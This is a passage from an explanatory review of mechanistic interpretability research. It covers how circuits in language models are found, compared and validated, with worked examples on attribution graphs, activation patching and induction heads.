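# How Circuits in Language Models Combine into Reasoning, Abstraction and Multilingual Ability

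## What circuits are and what it means for them to compose

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its developers choose the architecture and the training data, but training sets the billions of numbers inside the network, and nobody writes down the steps by which the model adds two numbers or translates a sentence. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover those steps. Their main unit of explanation is the circuit, a set of components inside the model, together with the connections between them, that accounts for the model's behaviour on a given task. Researchers have described some small circuits, such as one that continues a phrase that occurred earlier in the text. They understand much less about larger abilities, such as reasoning in several steps or answering a question in Turkish about a fact that appeared mostly in English training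 text. It is an open question whether such abilities consist of small circuits in combination.

### The parts of a language model

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave a small 18-layer model the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and the model assigned a 65% probability to "basketball" coming next.

A fixed procedure cuts this text into tokens, rather than letters, before the model receives it. A token is a word or word fragment that a model reads or writes as one unit. The cuts can depend on trivial details. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) give the example of the name Ralph, which is one token after a space and two tokens, "R" and "alph", without one.

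Each token then becomes a vector, a list of some hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position from which every layer reads and to which it adds its output. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update as

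$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where $h_i^l$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is the output of that layer's attention heads and $f_i^l$ is the output of its MLP layer. Since layers only ever add, whatever an early layer writes stays available until a later layer cancels it. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In the Jordan prompt the final position is the word "of", so something about basketball has to reach "of" from a name that stands several tokens earlier.

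Attention heads move information by reading from the residual stream at one position and writing to it at another. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads is separate from what it carries over. MLP layers, which are made of neurons, transform the information at a single position.

A team at Google DeepMind worked out what each of these parts does in almost the same task. It used Pythia 2.8B, an openly available model, and 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players whose sport the model already predicted with more than 50% probability. The first two layers combine the tokens of the name at the position of its last token, because neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone determines a sport. MLP layers 2 to 6 (counting from 0) turn the combined name into a representation of the person, from which a linear formula can read the sport. An attention head in layer 16, L16H20,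 then extracts the sport. When the team replaced everything from layer 16 onward with a linear readout built from this head's weights, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. The team then also removed the rest of the prompt and the attention heads from layer 2 onward. The reduced model still got up to 94% of the athletes right, or 85% when the MLP layers after layer 6 were left out too.

The content that passes between such components is usually thought to consist of features. A feature is a direction or sparse unit in a model's activity that responds to a recognisable property of the text; the token "dog", for instance, may activate features for "animal" and "pet". In language models, it seems rare for a neuron to represent just one feature. The likely reason is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap slightly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues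 (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was rarely active, the network represented extra features at overlapping angles. This overlap causes interference, so one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. Superposition also means that a component can have several unrelated functions, which Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, report for attention heads as well as neurons.

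The term "circuit" comes from work on image recognition, where Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, defined it as a subgraph of the network, made of features and the weighted connections between them. Later researchers extended the term to whole attention heads and MLP layers, so two published circuits for the same ability can look quite different. The DeepMind team described its circuit in terms of heads and layers, averaged over many athletes. Ameisen and colleagues described theirs in terms of features, for one prompt, using a diagram called an attribution graph. They found two paths. One starts at the words "plays" and "sport" and raises the probability of basketball, football and other sports. The other starts at the athlete's name, raises the probability of basketball and lowers that of football. Suppressing the features at the start of either path changed the output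 a great deal but changed the other path comparatively little, which is good evidence that the two work in parallel. However, the method holds fixed where each attention head reads from, so it doesn't explain why the heads read from those positions.

### Wiring, reuse and chaining

Researchers use "composition" for at least three different things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

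Wiring means that one component reads what another wrote. In Pythia 2.8B, several heads in later layers get much of their effect on the answer from the output of L16H20, which they read at the position of the athlete's name. Elhage and colleagues express the strength of such a link as the matrix product $W_I^2 W_O^1$ of the later component's input weights and the earlier component's output weights. If the earlier component writes in directions that the later one does not read, the product is close to zero and the two do not interact, even though they share a residual stream. A large product does not guarantee that two components interact. Ameisen and colleagues found that, because of interference, many strong links join features that are never active on the same text.

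Reuse means that the same component serves several tasks. The clearest early example is in the image network studied by Olah and colleagues, where one family of curve detectors feeds into later detectors for circles, spirals and curved surfaces. Researchers have also found different tasks in language models that share attention heads and large parts of a circuit. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to interpret this overlap cautiously. A shared head may respond to different facts when the task changes, and its output may affect later components differently, so two tasks can use the same components without sharing a mechanism.

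Chaining means that the result of one computation becomes the input of the next. Given "The sport that Michael Jordan plays was invented by", a model that chains would first arrive at basketball and then use that to get James Naismith. A model could also give the right name without chaining if its training text had mentioned Jordan and Naismith together often enough. Chaining inside a model requires wiring, because the second computation has to read the output of the first. Wiring can also exist without chaining, as in the heads that read from L16H20, which mostly pass along an answer the model has already found. A chain may involve no reuse if both of its steps run on components that are used for nothing else.

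### Three possible answers

One explanation for large abilities is that models build them from reusable circuits. *CircuitTree* (2026) reports that many researchers see a modern network as a composition of many sub-networks with independent capabilities. It also reports that the experimental support has been thin. Earlier work joined two circuits, or at most a handful, and counted the result as a success if the joined circuit still performed the original separate tasks, which is a much weaker test than whether it gained a new ability. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) offers a theoretical framework that specifies more exactly what reuse requires. In this framework, a module is either a skill (a local operation) or a routing mechanism, which selects intermediate information and passes it on. A module works wherever its local prerequisites hold if training has properly separated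 it out, but an "entangled" template of a whole solution stays tied to the contexts in which the model learned it.

Another answer is that circuits share representations rather than machinery. On this view, a model stores content in a common format, and separate machinery for each task or language reads it. For example, the DeepMind team fed the model only athletes' names, with no question or mention of sport, and could still read each athlete's sport from an early layer with only a small loss of accuracy. The model apparently looks up the sport whenever the name appears. Any number of later components could use that result without sharing any parts.

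The remaining answer is that a large ability is a collection of overlapping special-purpose rules, none of which performs the task as a person would describe it. Addition is the standard example. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, computes 36+59, Ameisen and colleagues find one pathway that works only on the last digits (6 and 9 give a number ending in 5) and others that estimate the rough size of the sum. Together these give 95. Suppressing the features for the final 6 made the model answer 98, which keeps the correct tens digit and has the last digit of 9+9. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91, so the explanation is good but incomplete. Nikankin and colleagues had earlier called this arrangement a "bag of heuristics".

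Evidence on how consistent circuits are across inputs also does not settle whether models reuse circuits or rely on special-purpose rules. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares the circuit for each single input with the consensus circuit for the whole task. The consensus circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the single-input circuit when circuits were made of large components, but only 3.9% when they were made of neurons. The first figure fits reusable circuits, while the second fits special-purpose rules. The second may instead reflect superposition, which would make neurons the wrong unit to count. Recurrence is also limited evidence of reuse, since a component can appear on every input without mattering much to the task.

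The three answers do come apart in what they predict for cases outside the training data.

| How large abilities arise | A new combination of known skills | A new language |
|---|---|---|
| From reusable circuits | Works wherever the output of one circuit is in a form that the next can read, and uses the same components as the skills do separately | Existing circuits do the work once the new words reach them; damage to one of these circuits harms the task in every language |
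| From shared representations with separate readers | The content is available, but the combination fails if training has produced no machinery that reads it for this purpose | Knowledge carries over, while producing the language needs machinery of its own, so comprehension should run ahead of writing |
| From overlapping special-purpose rules | Works close to familiar combinations and fails irregularly further away | Little carries over except through words and symbols that the languages share |

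These are tendencies, and all three could be true of different parts of one model. Rules can also recombine, though not always usefully. Elhage and colleagues found in their one-layer models that a head that makes both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" more likely must also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely, because it stores the two halves of each phrase separately. Test scores alone will seldom show which answer is right, since a large enough set of rules passes most tests. Researchers have to change something inside the model and see which tasks it then does worse on.

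### Why several languages make a good test

Cross-lingual transfer occurs when a model uses in one language an ability or fact it learned mainly in another. It is useful for studying composition because translating a prompt changes almost every token while preserving the meaning. Most other pairs of tasks differ in both content and wording, and a component they share might be responding to either. If the same components perform the same function on an English prompt and its Japanese translation, shared wording is unlikely to explain the overlap.

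The first stage of the athlete circuit starts from particular tokens, and the same name in Japanese script has entirely different tokens. Either the model has a second lookup for the Japanese spelling, or its early layers map both spellings to one representation in the middle of the model, from which the same later components can read the sport. A correct answer in both languages doesn't show which of these is true, since the model may have learned the fact twice. The test is also less clean between languages that share a script, because some tokens can be the same in both. A French prompt about Michael Jordan contains the same name as the English one, and often the same numerals and punctuation.

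### Why the answer matters

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals such as controlling it. They list several aims for the field, including predicting how a model will act in untested situations and when it might acquire a specific ability. How much studying the parts helps with those aims depends on how the parts combine. A hundred skills make 4,950 pairs, and far more combinations of three or four. If abilities are built from reusable circuits, a researcher who knows the hundred circuits and the conditions under which one can feed another could predict which combinations will work. If abilities share representations but use separate circuits to read them, the researcher would also need to know which of those reading circuits exist. If abilities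 are a collection of special-purpose rules, people would have to test each combination that worried them.

Most detailed accounts of a model's computation explain one prompt at a time. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) regard interference between weights as a central difficulty in moving from these to a general account of the model.

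## How circuits are found, compared and checked

Calling a set of model components a circuit means claiming that changing them changes a particular behaviour, while changing the rest of the model has little effect on it. Researchers test such claims by altering activity inside the model and measuring the output. They must choose, among other things, which prompts to compare and what to substitute for the activity they remove. Several studies from 2026 show that these choices can make one mechanism look like several, or make different mechanisms look the same.

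### Activation patching on one pair of prompts

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from Meta. They used pairs of prompts like "The parents", which should continue with "are", and "The parent", which should continue with "is". They scored each run by subtracting the logit of one verb form from the logit of the other. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. If $m$ is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", it should be positive for "The parents" and negative for "The parent".

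Activation patching takes three runs:

1. The researcher runs the model on "The parents" and stores the activity of every component.
2. The researcher does the same for "The parent".
3. The researcher runs the model on "The parents" again, but gives one component, such as a single attention head, the activity it had on "The parent". Everything later in the model computes as usual from whatever reaches it.

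The resulting change in $m$ is the indirect effect of the component:

$$\mathrm{IE}(v) = m\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(v = v(x'))\big) - m(x)$$

Here $x$ is "The parents", $x'$ is "The parent", $v(x')$ is the component's activity on $x'$, and "do" marks a value that the researcher sets directly. The effect is "indirect" because it is the part of the prompt's influence that passes through $v$. Suppose $m$ is 4 on "The parents". If patching a head lowers $m$ to 1, the indirect effect is −3, and much of the information about grammatical number passes through that head. If $m$ stays at 4, either the head carries no information about grammatical number or other components compensate for the change.

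We can also run the swap in reverse, starting from "The parent" and inserting one component's activity from "The parents". This tests whether the component is sufficient to bring back "are", whereas the swap above tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results if, for example, two heads each encode whether the noun is singular or plural. Replacing one may change nothing because the other still works, but inserting either might be enough to bring back "are".

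The choice of second prompt determines what the test can detect. Both prompts here are short English phrases that call for a verb, so a component that responds only to those shared features behaves identically in both runs and has an indirect effect of zero. The resulting circuit covers the choice between singular and plural but omits components that do the same work for both prompts, even though the model still uses them. A circuit found this way with French prompts would omit whatever makes the model write French.

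Researchers can also patch a single connection by changing what one component passes to another. ACDC, a widely used algorithm, finds a circuit by starting with the whole model and removing every connection whose patching changes the model's predictions by less than a chosen threshold.

### A faster approximation

Patching each connection separately is slow. Pythia 1.4B, a small model by current standards, has 80,581 connections between its attention heads and MLP layers. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, needed about 736 hours of GPU time to extract their circuits from five models of that size or smaller. Attribution patching avoids the third run by estimating its result:

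$$\mathrm{IE}(v) \approx \big(v(x') - v(x)\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

The derivative gives the rate at which $m$ responds to a tiny change in the component, and the formula assumes that this rate holds for the whole change. One backward pass gives the derivatives for all components. The estimate is inaccurate where the response is curved. For example, if a component is already so active that more activity would barely change $m$, its derivative is near zero, even if removing the component would ruin the answer. A common remedy, integrated gradients, averages the derivative at several points between the two values.

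The approximation can still reduce accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared ACDC with an integrated-gradients method, using circuits of equal size. In the four larger Pythia models, the ACDC circuits recovered 79–99% of the full model's accuracy on a copying task, while the gradient-based circuits recovered only 2–15%. The gradient method ranks each connection independently, so it can keep a connection while discarding the one that feeds it. Arora and colleagues had better results with RelP, a gradient method that replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear ones before taking the derivative, so a fast gradient method need not lose this much accuracy.

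### Testing a finished circuit

The main test is faithfulness. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, write it as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(G)$ is the score of the full model, $m(C)$ the score when only the circuit works normally, and $m(\varnothing)$ the score when nothing does. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than a disabled one. Values above 1 are possible, since disabling the rest of the model may remove components that were working against the answer.

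Completeness is the same formula applied to everything outside the circuit. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, the remainder should score close to 0. Bayat Makou and colleagues measure minimality, or how small the circuit is, as the share of the model's connections that it keeps. Minimality conflicts with faithfulness because adding connections usually brings a circuit's behavior closer to the full model's.

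A circuit can pass these tests without being a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed equal parts of simple addition and questions about which object is in which box, then took the top 5% of connections in Llama 3.1 8B as the circuit. It had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. Circuits found on each task alone did no better on their own task (0.92 on addition and 0.60 on the boxes). They failed on the other task, where the addition circuit scored −0.17 and the box circuit 0.12. The mixed circuit was mostly the two separate circuits combined, with only 2% of its connections belonging to neither.

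Faithfulness also depends on how strictly the researcher disables the rest of the model. In many studies, a component with one connection in the circuit keeps all of its outgoing connections active. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared this lenient test with one that keeps only the selected connections, using a core of connections that recurred under all their conditions. In Pythia 1.4B, accuracy was 0.85 higher under the lenient test, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of an apparently faithful circuit's performance may therefore come from connections outside it.

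### Overlap and its chance level

To compare two circuits, researchers usually divide the number of units the circuits share by the number of units that appear in either. In a model with 10,000 units, for example, two 100-unit circuits that share 25 units contain 175 different units in total, so their overlap is 25/175, or 0.14. This is almost thirty times the overlap expected by chance. If both circuits were chosen at random, each unit of one would have a 1 in 100 chance of appearing in the other, so they would share about 1 unit and have an overlap of 1/199, or 0.005.

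The overlap expected by chance rises steeply with circuit size. Two random circuits of 5,000 units in the same model would share about 2,500 units, an overlap of 0.33. An overlap figure is therefore hard to interpret without the sizes of the circuits.

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) shows that the way software breaks ties can make two models appear to share a mechanism. Sheng and Fu trained models to predict the next step of short logical proofs, then compared an ordinary model with one in which training had held 75% of the weights at zero. For each model, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in the circuit. The lists had an overlap of 0.666, but many heads had equal scores, and the software broke ties by the order in which it listed the heads, which was the same for both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the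 ties at random, leaving the circuits and scores unchanged, the overlap fell to 0.028.

Groups of connections in the two models had an overlap of 0.163, against 0.155 for random choices weighted by the same scores. Extracting a circuit twice from the same model gave an overlap of 0.78–0.80, but for the sparse model this was only slightly above the chance level of 0.75–0.77.

An overlap well above chance doesn't show that the shared units do the same job in both tasks. In the experiment with additions and boxes, 28% of the mixed circuit's connections belonged to both single-task circuits. Since each circuit contained 5% of the model's connections, the two single-task circuits must have had an overlap of at least 0.16, compared with about 0.03 by chance. Yet neither single-task circuit could do the other's task. Some shared components probably perform a general function that many tasks need,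 and others may pass on different information in each task.

### One mechanism, many circuits

Low overlap between circuits is also unreliable as evidence of separate mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by changing the words in a task while keeping the task the same. Each prompt consisted of five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five words again, and the model had to produce the target. The words came from four frequency bands, with a mixed set as a control. ACDC produced 75 circuits from three fresh sets of prompts for each of the five conditions and five Pythia models.

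In Pythia 1.4B, circuits from different frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.366, and only 15% of all selected connections appeared in every condition. But circuits found on different prompts from the same band had an overlap of only 0.385, so most of the apparent difference between bands was variation that also occurs within a band. Someone who found only one circuit per band might wrongly conclude that the model copies rare words differently from common ones.

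The connections were much more uniform in what they did. When the team added the connections unique to one band to the common core, accuracy on the other bands rose by 97% as much as on the band itself in Pythia 1.4B, and by 81% as much in the smallest model. The team also replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value on a prompt from another band. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the inserted value at least 94% of the time. Connections still helped their own band slightly more, but this advantage vanished when the team disabled connections by setting them to zero instead of substituting activity from another prompt. This last result is weak because setting connections to zero left the larger models close to chance on the task.

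The team attributes this to redundancy. If several routes carry the same information, any one of them can be removed as long as the others remain. ACDC has to keep one, and tiny differences between prompts can determine which one it keeps. A repeat with subject-verb agreement gave a similar result, although one of the five models kept a small but statistically significant advantage on its own band.

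These findings are informative only if the tests can detect separate mechanisms. To check this, the team trained ten small models on a task with two rules: copy a word from the prompt, or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules, and a separate test confirmed that six of them used different components for the two rules. In these six, circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, against a chance level of 0.14. Components specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, whereas circuits for the same rule reached 99.9% of their usual accuracy on each other's prompts.

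### One task, several mechanisms

Changing a task's structure affects its circuit more than changing how rare its words are. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four common test tasks by altering their complexity, wording or subject matter. One variant had three people in a sentence instead of two. They checked whether a circuit found on one variant remained faithful on another, using GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Of 136 pairs of variants, circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In Qwen, a circuit for retrieving the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task and 0.27 when retrieving the eighth.

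The seven pairs that failed both ways are the best evidence that a single task can involve different mechanisms. The 86 pairs that failed only one way are ambiguous, because one mechanism may contain the other or the two may only partly overlap. Some failures may also come from the extraction. Rai and colleagues' margin of error does not rule this out, because they estimated it by resampling the test prompts rather than by extracting the circuits again.

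Overlap did not predict these outcomes well. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for those that failed both ways. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which connections matter for each, then extracting one circuit per group. The groups largely separated the two variants in all seven of the clearest cases. For pairs that transferred in at least one direction, grouping did not consistently reveal more structure than a random split of the prompts.

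### Attribution graphs

All of these circuits consist of attention heads and MLP layers, which can have several functions each because of superposition. Ameisen and colleagues trace features instead. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute for the model's MLP layers made of sparse and more readable features. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones:

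$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ is the activity of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the transcoder's estimate of the real MLP output. JumpReLU keeps a feature at zero until its input passes a threshold. Training penalises both inaccurate estimates and having many features active at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token, and its error was 21.7%. The largest for the team's 18-layer model had 10 million features, with 88 active on a typical token, and an error of 11.5%.

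When the transcoder replaced the MLP layers in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only half of the test prompts, which excluded easy ones. The team therefore builds a separate, more accurate substitute for each prompt. They measure the transcoder's error at every layer and position and add it back as an "error node". They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine where each head reads from, and the factors by which the model rescales its residual stream. The resulting substitute reproduces the original output exactly on that prompt, though not necessarily by the same steps.

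With these parts frozen, one feature's direct influence on another is a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the source feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its link to the target. The influences on a feature add up to its total input. An attribution graph shows them as arrows running from the prompt's tokens, through features, to the output. No arrows lead into an error node, so a path that reaches one cannot go back any further. Since even short prompts can produce millions of arrows, the team removes the less important ones, typically cutting the number of nodes tenfold and losing about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

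The graph is only a hypothesis about the real model, so the team checks it by intervening on that model. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features for writing the corresponding initial. When the team reversed the activity of each word's features in the real model, the features for that word's initial weakened as predicted. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened a feature for writing "DA". "National" had little influence in the graph. The team suspects that it mainly affects where attention heads read from, which the graph omits. The interventions also hold attention patterns fixed, so they cannot reveal this effect either.

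Across many pairs of features, the strength of influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature from the real model. This is good support for the links overall, but long paths are less reliable. When the team made the same change in the substitute and in the real model, the effects were fairly similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) but differed more with each further layer. A cross-layer transcoder can also merge steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a chain of features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other, and this chain was missing from the cross-layer graph. If the real model has that chain, the cross-layer graph is wrong about the steps even though its output is right.

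In a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team reported that its graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts it tried. The best-known examples, such as a two-step question about the state containing Dallas and a request for antonyms in three languages, come from those successes. They show that a mechanism exists but give little idea of how common it is.

### Circuits made of plain neurons

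Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of a model's own neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of trained features, which researchers had adopted because they thought neurons were too tangled to give small circuits. The team found its circuits using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four kinds of subject-verb agreement, and tested them on 40 more. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 MLP neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness and completeness. Earlier studies had measured the output of the MLP layer, after it mixes its neurons together. Measuring the neurons before that step made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

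Neurons belong to the real model, so a circuit made of them has no reconstruction error, but it is not always easier to understand. In this study, a circuit of selected neurons and connections needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness. The sentences also followed fixed templates, which makes it more likely that the same neurons will matter each time. Neuron-level circuits agreed little across inputs in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, so a small circuit for one kind of sentence may be only a small part of what the model uses for the whole task.

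### Which comparisons researchers can rely on

Overlap between circuits helps identify components that a model may reuse. An overlap score is informative only when compared with the overlap expected by chance for circuits of the same size and the overlap between two circuits extracted under the same conditions. For example, an overlap of 0.37 between an English and a Japanese circuit would suggest separate mechanisms if two English circuits overlapped by 0.8, but not if they overlapped by 0.39. Scores from different papers are rarely comparable because the papers may count different things (heads, connections or neurons) and break ties differently.

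A better test is whether each circuit can perform the other's task when only its own selected connections are active. If both can, they are probably interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues have shown that this test can correctly give a negative result. If only one circuit can perform the other's task, that supports a weaker claim, and a larger circuit may succeed merely because it contains more connections.

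Removing selected components can show what they contribute. Sheng and Fu removed the components that appeared in the circuits for compound proofs but in none of the circuits for the simpler proofs they combine. In the sparse model, accuracy on the five kinds of compound proof fell from 0.975–1.000 to 0.295–0.940, while accuracy on the simpler proofs stayed above 0.99. The result comes from one trained model, and the size of the effect varied a lot between tasks. Still, it is much stronger evidence for components specific to combining proofs than any of their overlap figures.

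The most dependable claims from attribution graphs concern a few links that researchers have also tested in the real model. A missing link is only weak evidence of no influence, because the influence may run through attention patterns or error nodes. Even when transfer between circuits of heads and layers succeeds, the features inside those components may differ. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not test for such differences, so a head shared by two languages could still carry different features in each.

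## How attention heads combine to copy words, meanings and operations

In one of the best understood cases of composition in a language model, two attention heads together can continue a repeated phrase, which neither could do alone. The first head writes a vector to the residual stream, and the second reads it. Larger models also contain heads that copy a word's meaning rather than its tokens, and heads that pass on which operation a prompt requires.

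### Where a head looks and what it copies

An attention head gives a weight to each position in the text so far, then copies a transformed version of what it reads there. In the notation of Elhage and colleagues, the output of a head at position $i$ is

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\big(x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j\big)$$

where $x_i$ is the residual stream at the position the head writes to and $x_j$ is the stream at a position it reads from. The matrix $W_{QK}$ compares a "query" computed from $x_i$ with a "key" computed from $x_j$, and the softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1. This decides where the head looks. The matrix $W_{OV}$ decides what it copies, by turning $x_j$ into a "value" and then into an output.

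In the first layer the residual stream contains little besides the tokens themselves, so a head can only compare one token with another. In later layers the stream also contains the output of earlier heads. A later head (2) can read the output of an earlier head (1) in three ways:

| Route | Matrix product | What the earlier head changes |
|---|---|---|
| Query | $(W_{QK}^{2})^{\top} W_{OV}^{1}$ | What the current position matches |
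| Key | $W_{QK}^{2} W_{OV}^{1}$ | Which positions count as a match |
| Value | $W_{OV}^{2} W_{OV}^{1}$ | What the later head copies |

Elhage and colleagues measure a link by taking the overall size of the product of two matrices, dividing it by the sizes of both matrices, and subtracting the value expected for random matrices of the same shape. Two heads can easily have no interaction because each reads from and writes to only a small part of the residual stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions.

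The value route makes two heads act like one. If the first head copies from the subject of a clause and the second copies from the previous clause, the pair copies from the subject of the previous clause. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of layers, so virtual heads could matter a lot in large models. But removing all of them from a two-layer model had little effect on its predictions. The query and key routes change which positions the later head attends to, an effect no single head could reproduce.

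### The induction head, step by step

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" near the start and the model has just read "Mrs" again. If we treat each word as one token, the steps are:

1. In an early layer, a "previous-token head" at the position of "Dursley" looks back one token and writes a vector there that encodes "the token before this one was Mrs".
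2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the new "Mrs". The key at "Dursley" includes the vector from step 1, so the two match and the head gives "Dursley" most of its weight.
3. The induction head copies "Dursley" to the current position, which raises the probability of "Dursley" as the next token.

The earlier "Mrs" isn't the best match, because the key depends on the token before each position. The link between the heads runs through the key route, and its contribution to the score for "Dursley" is roughly

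$$x_{\text{Mrs}}^{\top}\; W_{QK}^{2} W_{OV}^{1}\; x_{\text{Mrs}}$$

The product in the middle therefore has to give high scores when the same token is on both sides. Such matrices tend to have positive eigenvalues, and the induction heads in the two-layer model had strongly positive eigenvalues for both the matching and copying steps. Elhage and colleagues do not treat positive eigenvalues as proof, but they also found that the heads continued repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together could not help.

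This small circuit involves both wiring and chaining, since the second head depends on the output of the first. It applies to any pair of tokens, unlike a list of memorised phrases. But even the two-layer model was more complicated than it first seemed. Elhage and colleagues later corrected a software bug in their diagram of its links, and the new version showed that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

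### Do induction heads explain in-context learning?

In-context learning is a model's use of earlier text in a prompt to improve its later predictions, without changing its weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most of this learning (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). They studied 34 models and measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Loss is lower when a model gives the correct token a higher probability.

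In every model with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token, on average, about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads formed during the same period. The models' errors also changed. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before "Mrs Potter", and one model was worse at predicting that first "Potter" after the jump.

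Two things that develop together need not be cause and effect, so the team changed the architecture. They let each head mix the key at each position with the key at the position before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets the mixing weight $\sigma(\alpha)$, which lies between 0 and 1. The change gives every head the information that a previous-token head would otherwise supply. With this change, one-layer models, which normally show little in-context learning, developed it, and deeper models developed it earlier. The team also removed individual heads from trained models and found that in small models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads.

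This is strong causal evidence for small models. The team did not run the removal experiments on its largest models, and it calls its evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in those models correlational. Two years later, in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues wrote that relatively little was known about how varied induction heads are and how they emerge.

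Olsson and colleagues also found that some heads in a 13-billion-parameter model both repeated random tokens and did something more abstract. When a passage was given in English, French and German, one of these heads attended at each word to an earlier translation of the word that should come next, even though the word order differed. On random text, it scored 0.85 for attending to the right token but only 0.20 for copying it. Its output also did not always directly raise the probability of the right translation, and the team suspects that later layers process it further.

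### Copying meanings

Translation is hard to explain as token-by-token copying because a phrase and its translation can split into different numbers of tokens, as the French "pommes de terre" and the English "potatoes" do. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that language models also have "concept induction heads", which copy whole words by meaning. The term "dual-route" comes from a theory in psychology that people read both by converting letters to sounds and by recognising whole words. Some patients with brain injuries seem to have lost the first route, including one who read "canary" aloud as "parrot".

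To find these heads, the team used words that consist of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". A prompt contained some random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again and the first token, "w". In a corrupted version, the team replaced everything in the first half with other random tokens, so there was nothing to copy. They then patched the output of one head from the intact prompt into the corrupted one, at the position just before the second "w", and measured the change in the probability of "ax" one position later:

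$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\Big(P(c_2 \mid \text{head } h \text{ patched}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted prompt})\Big)$$

$C$ is a set of 1,024 names and other multi-token expressions, and $c_2$ is the second token of each. A head that copies one token at a time should promote "w" at this point, so a rise in "ax" suggests the head copies the whole word. To find token-copying heads, the team replaced the word with random tokens and measured the probability of the first random token.

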